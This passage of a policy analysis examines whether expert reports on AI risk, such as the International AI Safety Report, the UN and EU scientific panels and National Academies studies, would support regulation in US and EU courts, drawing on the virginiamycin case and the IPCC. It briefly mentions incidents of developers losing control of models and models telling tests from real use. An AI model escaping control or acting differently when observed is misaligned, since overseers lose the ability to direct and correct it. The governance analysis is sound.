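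The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report define loss of control differently. The panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under the report's definition, regaining control must also be impossible or extremely costly. An incident that engineers end within a few days could meet the first definition but not the second. If an agency quoted both sources without noting the difference, its opponents could easily object.

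Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. That may matter for public debate, but it would matter less in court, because a US agency would use the definition in its statute. Similarly, the Fish and Wildlife Service could use the IPCC's projections for polar bears without adopting the IPCC's definition of "likely".

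Speed is the best feature of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, the same summer as the incident, though only as an "advance unedited version". According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

### A study by the National Academies

A US agency that wanted a report suited to its own statute could pay the National Academies for one, or Congress could order one, as it did for Yucca Mountain. Such a study often costs a million dollars or more, which is still much less than the cost of training a frontier model. It usually takes one to two years, long enough for the models to change considerably before the report is finished.

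The Academies have already done one study of AI and biological risks, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the Defense Department to commission. It came out in March 2025, about 17 months after the order. The committee concluded that the AI tools of the time could help design simple biological structures such as toxins, but could not design a new virus. Before the end of that year, researchers had used a biological model to design a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria. The finding may still have been right about viruses that threaten people, but an agency could no longer quote the general statement without qualifying it.

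The 2025 study also concentrated on specialised biological tools, not on chatbots that advise novices, so it addresses a different question from the one the testing rule raises. The department would need to ask a narrower question, such as how much better untrained people perform laboratory work with a model above 10²⁶ operations than with a smaller model or a search engine. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost part of its formaldehyde case because it asked the Academies a question whose answer it could not use.

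The Academies can work faster. Their 2025 review of the evidence on greenhouse gases appeared within about two months of the EPA's proposal to repeal its climate finding. But that committee could draw on decades of published research, while an AI committee might have to wait for researchers to run the experiments.

A National Academies study is still probably the best alternative for a US court. A named committee would adopt the findings, members who disagreed could say so in writing, and the White House's peer-review rules would generally spare the agency a second review. The Academies also have long experience with classified studies, which could help them handle dangerous biological data.

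### California skipped the record

California used an expert report in a way that largely avoids the problems of judicial review. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished the report in June. The report favoured more transparency, third-party assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but did not argue for or against any particular bill.

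Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and his office presented the law as building on the report. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The legislature followed the experts' advice where it had the votes, but the final law leaves out the outside audits that an earlier version of the bill required.

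The *State Farm* test applies to agencies, not legislatures, so nobody can sue California on the ground that the working group's evidence was too thin to satisfy it. SB 53 also sets its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the text, so no state official has to show why that number is better than 10²⁵.

The evidence could still matter if a developer brought a First Amendment challenge to the duty to publish, as Monsanto and the wheat growers did to the glyphosate warning. The state could defend this duty more easily than a duty to publish a statement the company disagrees with, because a safety framework is the company's own account of what it does. But the state would want to show that the disclosure serves a real purpose, and a report by a respected working group would help.

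Speed was also less of a problem, since only a year passed between the veto and the new law. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. An expert panel that wants quick results in the United States may therefore do better to persuade legislators than to wait for an agency to cite it.

### Europe's panel can ask for the data

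In the European Union, companies that offer general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

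European law thus already requires much of what the imaginary US rule would. Legislators chose the threshold, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that AI is dangerous before it asks a company to assess a model. It needs scientific evidence mainly for decisions about particular models.

The AI Act sets up a scientific panel to help with those decisions. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employees of an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must publish their interests, and the panel's opinions are public, apart from trade secrets and a few other exceptions.

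The panel has two powers that the writers of the AI Safety Report lack:

- It can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree.
- It can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer. One member makes the request on behalf of the panel, with the support of at least 20.

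The AI Office has two weeks to handle either one, though it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to evaluate a model, request changes to it or place it under the stricter duties for systemic risk. But the AI Office can also close the alert without acting. An American statute with the same design would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because the agency would still make the final decision.

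Only the panel member in charge of the task and two contributors may see the data a developer hands over, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security problem. If the panel votes on an alert, most members may have to rely on what those three colleagues can tell them. This restriction is a reasonable compromise when a document is about making pathogens, but it is frustrating when the document covers, for example, how a company trains its models to follow instructions.

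The panel has had little time to show what it can do. The Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026 and called a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly about safety incidents.

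### Where does the AI Safety Report come in?

The regulation on the scientific panel cites other EU legislation but no scientific reports, so the AI Safety Report has no formal role there. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more relevant. Developers can sign this voluntary document and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Safety Report discusses all four systemic risks that the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

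The clearest link between the two is Bengio, who chaired one of the groups of experts that drafted the Code. Under the Code, signatories looking for further risks must also consider information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The Code gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. The AI Office could endorse the AI Safety Report in the same way. Signatories would then have to consider it, but a company that refused to sign the Code would not.

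Endorsement would do little to help the Commission if a developer sued over a decision about its model. Under the leading case, which concerned pig and poultry feed, the court would consider whether the Commission had taken proper scientific advice.

### Virginiamycin

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed so that animals would grow faster. One of the drugs was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Denmark banned it in feed in 1998, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Doctors might then lose related antibiotics that they could need for dangerous infections.

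The European Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition about the antibiotic virginiamycin. In July 1998 the committee answered that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance actually spread from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new experiment on live rats, and the committee replied only that the experiment added nothing new. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that December.

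Pfizer sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that expert advice on such questions must rest on "excellence, independence and transparency". The Council could disagree with its experts, because they have scientific legitimacy but no political responsibility. But it had to give reasons at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question" (quoted in Segnana 2002, in *The Precautionary Principle*). The Council met that standard partly by using the committee's analysis. The committee had accepted much of the concern about resistance and differed mainly on whether to wait for better data.

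The court was strict about what counts as scientific advice. The committee's remark about the rats did not count, because the committee gave no reasons for it and had not followed its own procedures. An analysis by a standing committee did not count either, because that committee was not an independent scientific body and did not publish its work. The Council could use the rat study without a proper opinion on it only because the circumstances were exceptional and the Council already knew enough to judge the study.

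In a companion case, *Alpharma v. Council*, the same court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the committee about it. The Council could rely on the committee's opinions about related drugs and on reports from international and national bodies. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a public authority must consult the competent scientific committee even where no law requires it, unless the authority can act on an equivalent scientific basis.

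This resembles the American case about car exhaust, in which the EPA could depart from the National Academy of Sciences if it explained why. But European judges also ask whether the advisers were good enough, while American judges mostly ask what the agency did with the advice. European law is also more precautionary by default. To act on an uncertain risk to health, a US agency needs a statute with words like "may reasonably be anticipated", whereas EU institutions can rely on a general principle, though they still can't act on "mere conjecture".

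### Would the report pass the Pfizer test?

The AI Safety Report would do well on excellence. Its independence is less clear, because its advisers included government nominees and an adviser in the European AI Office, and its reviewers included the companies whose models it assesses, though neither group could dictate the text. Anyone can read the report, its list of contributors and its sources, so it is much more transparent than the standing committee in *Pfizer*, although outsiders can't see the review comments. A court would probably accept it as one of several sources, much as the court in *Alpharma* accepted the international reports.

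Relying on the report alone would be much riskier for the Commission. The AI Act created a scientific panel for exactly these questions, so a developer would argue that the Commission must hear from the panel first.

Suppose the Commission wants to place a model under the stricter duties although the model was trained with only half of 10²⁵ operations. The scientific panel advises against it because the model did badly on virology tests. The Commission can't overrule that advice by citing the AI Safety Report's finding that leading models match or beat experts, since that finding doesn't concern this model. But it might succeed if its own evaluators had retested the model with better instructions and internet access and got much higher scores, because those results would be on the same scientific level as the panel's reasons.

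The report would be more useful in cases where the panel had said nothing about a risk because nobody had asked it to. The Commission could then send the panel the report's relevant chapter and ask for an opinion on whether it applies to the model. That would take a few weeks and remove most of the legal doubt.

### Does AI need an IPCC?

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The UN panel and the AI Safety Report both partly fill that role. Supporters hope that governments that agree on the facts will find it easier to agree on rules. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that climate and biodiversity panels have helped countries act together when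 the panels balanced scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

Critics of the analogy have three main objections, and the first is speed. An IPCC assessment takes about seven years. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the true figure would be three to eight times the published one by the time the next annual report came out. An annual cycle is too slow for such figures, though it may be fast enough for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether safety frameworks reduce accidents.

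Secrecy is harder to fix. Anyone with a thermometer can help check the temperature record. In AI, by contrast, private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that even government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A panel that reviews only published studies can't correct for what companies leave out.

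The last objection is that AI lacks a theory comparable to the physics of the climate. No theory predicts what a new AI model will be able to do or whether it will follow instructions in an unfamiliar situation. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The UN panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions.

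This objection is the strongest scientifically, but it matters less in court. OSHA won its silica case largely with statistics on sick workers, not with a theory that predicted who would fall ill. IARC doesn't need one either when it classifies a chemical. IARC may be a better model for AI than the IPCC because it assesses one hazard at a time, gathers a small group without conflicts of interest and publishes a graded conclusion under the group's name. One working group could spend a week on whether current models help novices grow a dangerous virus, and another could do the same for cyberattacks a month later. As with glyphosate, regulators would still need a separate estimate of the risk.

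Line-by-line approval by governments is the part of the IPCC process least worth copying for an AI panel. The countries with the largest AI companies would have strong reasons to weaken the text, and AI changes too quickly for assessments to be held up by disputes like the one over the IPCC's timetable.

A different proposal is to monitor AI directly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If that body could inspect models or collect incident reports, it would produce evidence that the existing panels can only ask for. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so American developers might not cooperate.

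### Which changes are worth the cost?

The AI Safety Report could borrow the features that have helped other panels' work in court.

| Change | How it would help in court | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish review comments and replies | Shows which objections the authors considered, and why they rejected them | Some staff time; reviewers may be less frank |
| Grade the confidence in each key finding | Stops either side from overstating the evidence | Authors' time and some arguments |
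| Have named authors adopt each finding, with dissents | Answers the question of whose view it is | Some contributors may leave; opponents can quote the dissents |
| Update key findings every few months | Keeps old numbers out of new rules | Less review of each update; a permanent staff |
| Give the authors access to developers' data | Reduces the dependence on what companies choose to publish | Legal powers or agreements, secure facilities and long negotiations |

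Publishing the review comments would probably bring the most benefit for the least effort. The authors already have them, and the IPCC publishes tens of thousands for a single volume. Reviewers could remain anonymous if that kept them honest, since a judge needs to know the objection more than the reviewer's name. But comments from companies should identify the company, because readers will want to know when a developer asked for softer wording about its own product.

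Confidence grades would not take much work either. If five authors each spent two hours on each of 50 key findings, the total would be 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. They could use the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement. The finding that leading models score well on virology tests might get "robust evidence, high agreement", and the finding on novices "limited evidence, low agreement". The authors should not attach probabilities to events such as a loss of control unless they can explain where the numbers came from, because a made-up 5% would be easier to attack than no number.

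Recorded dissents would make the report more credible, but they would not always help a regulator. Divisions among the EPA's air advisers made it easier for one Administrator to defend keeping the old limit on fine particles, and a signed dissent on biological weapons could do the same for an official who preferred not to act. A careful agency could still use the dissent to answer the objection instead of guessing what the critics on the panel thought.

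Frequent updates also complicate rulemaking. If a rule takes a year to write and the panel updates its findings every three months, the agency will face about four new versions, and it can't restart the comment period for each. It could announce a cut-off date and reopen comments only if a later update changes a finding the rule depends on. The panel could help by listing the changes in each version.

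Access to developers' data would improve the science most, and the panel can't arrange it alone. Developers might agree to show unpublished tests to a few authors under a confidentiality agreement, but only a law could stop them from withdrawing when the results became embarrassing. Even with such a law, a US agency would still have to publish enough for commenters to challenge the rule, so secret data would be most useful for deciding which experiments to repeat in public.
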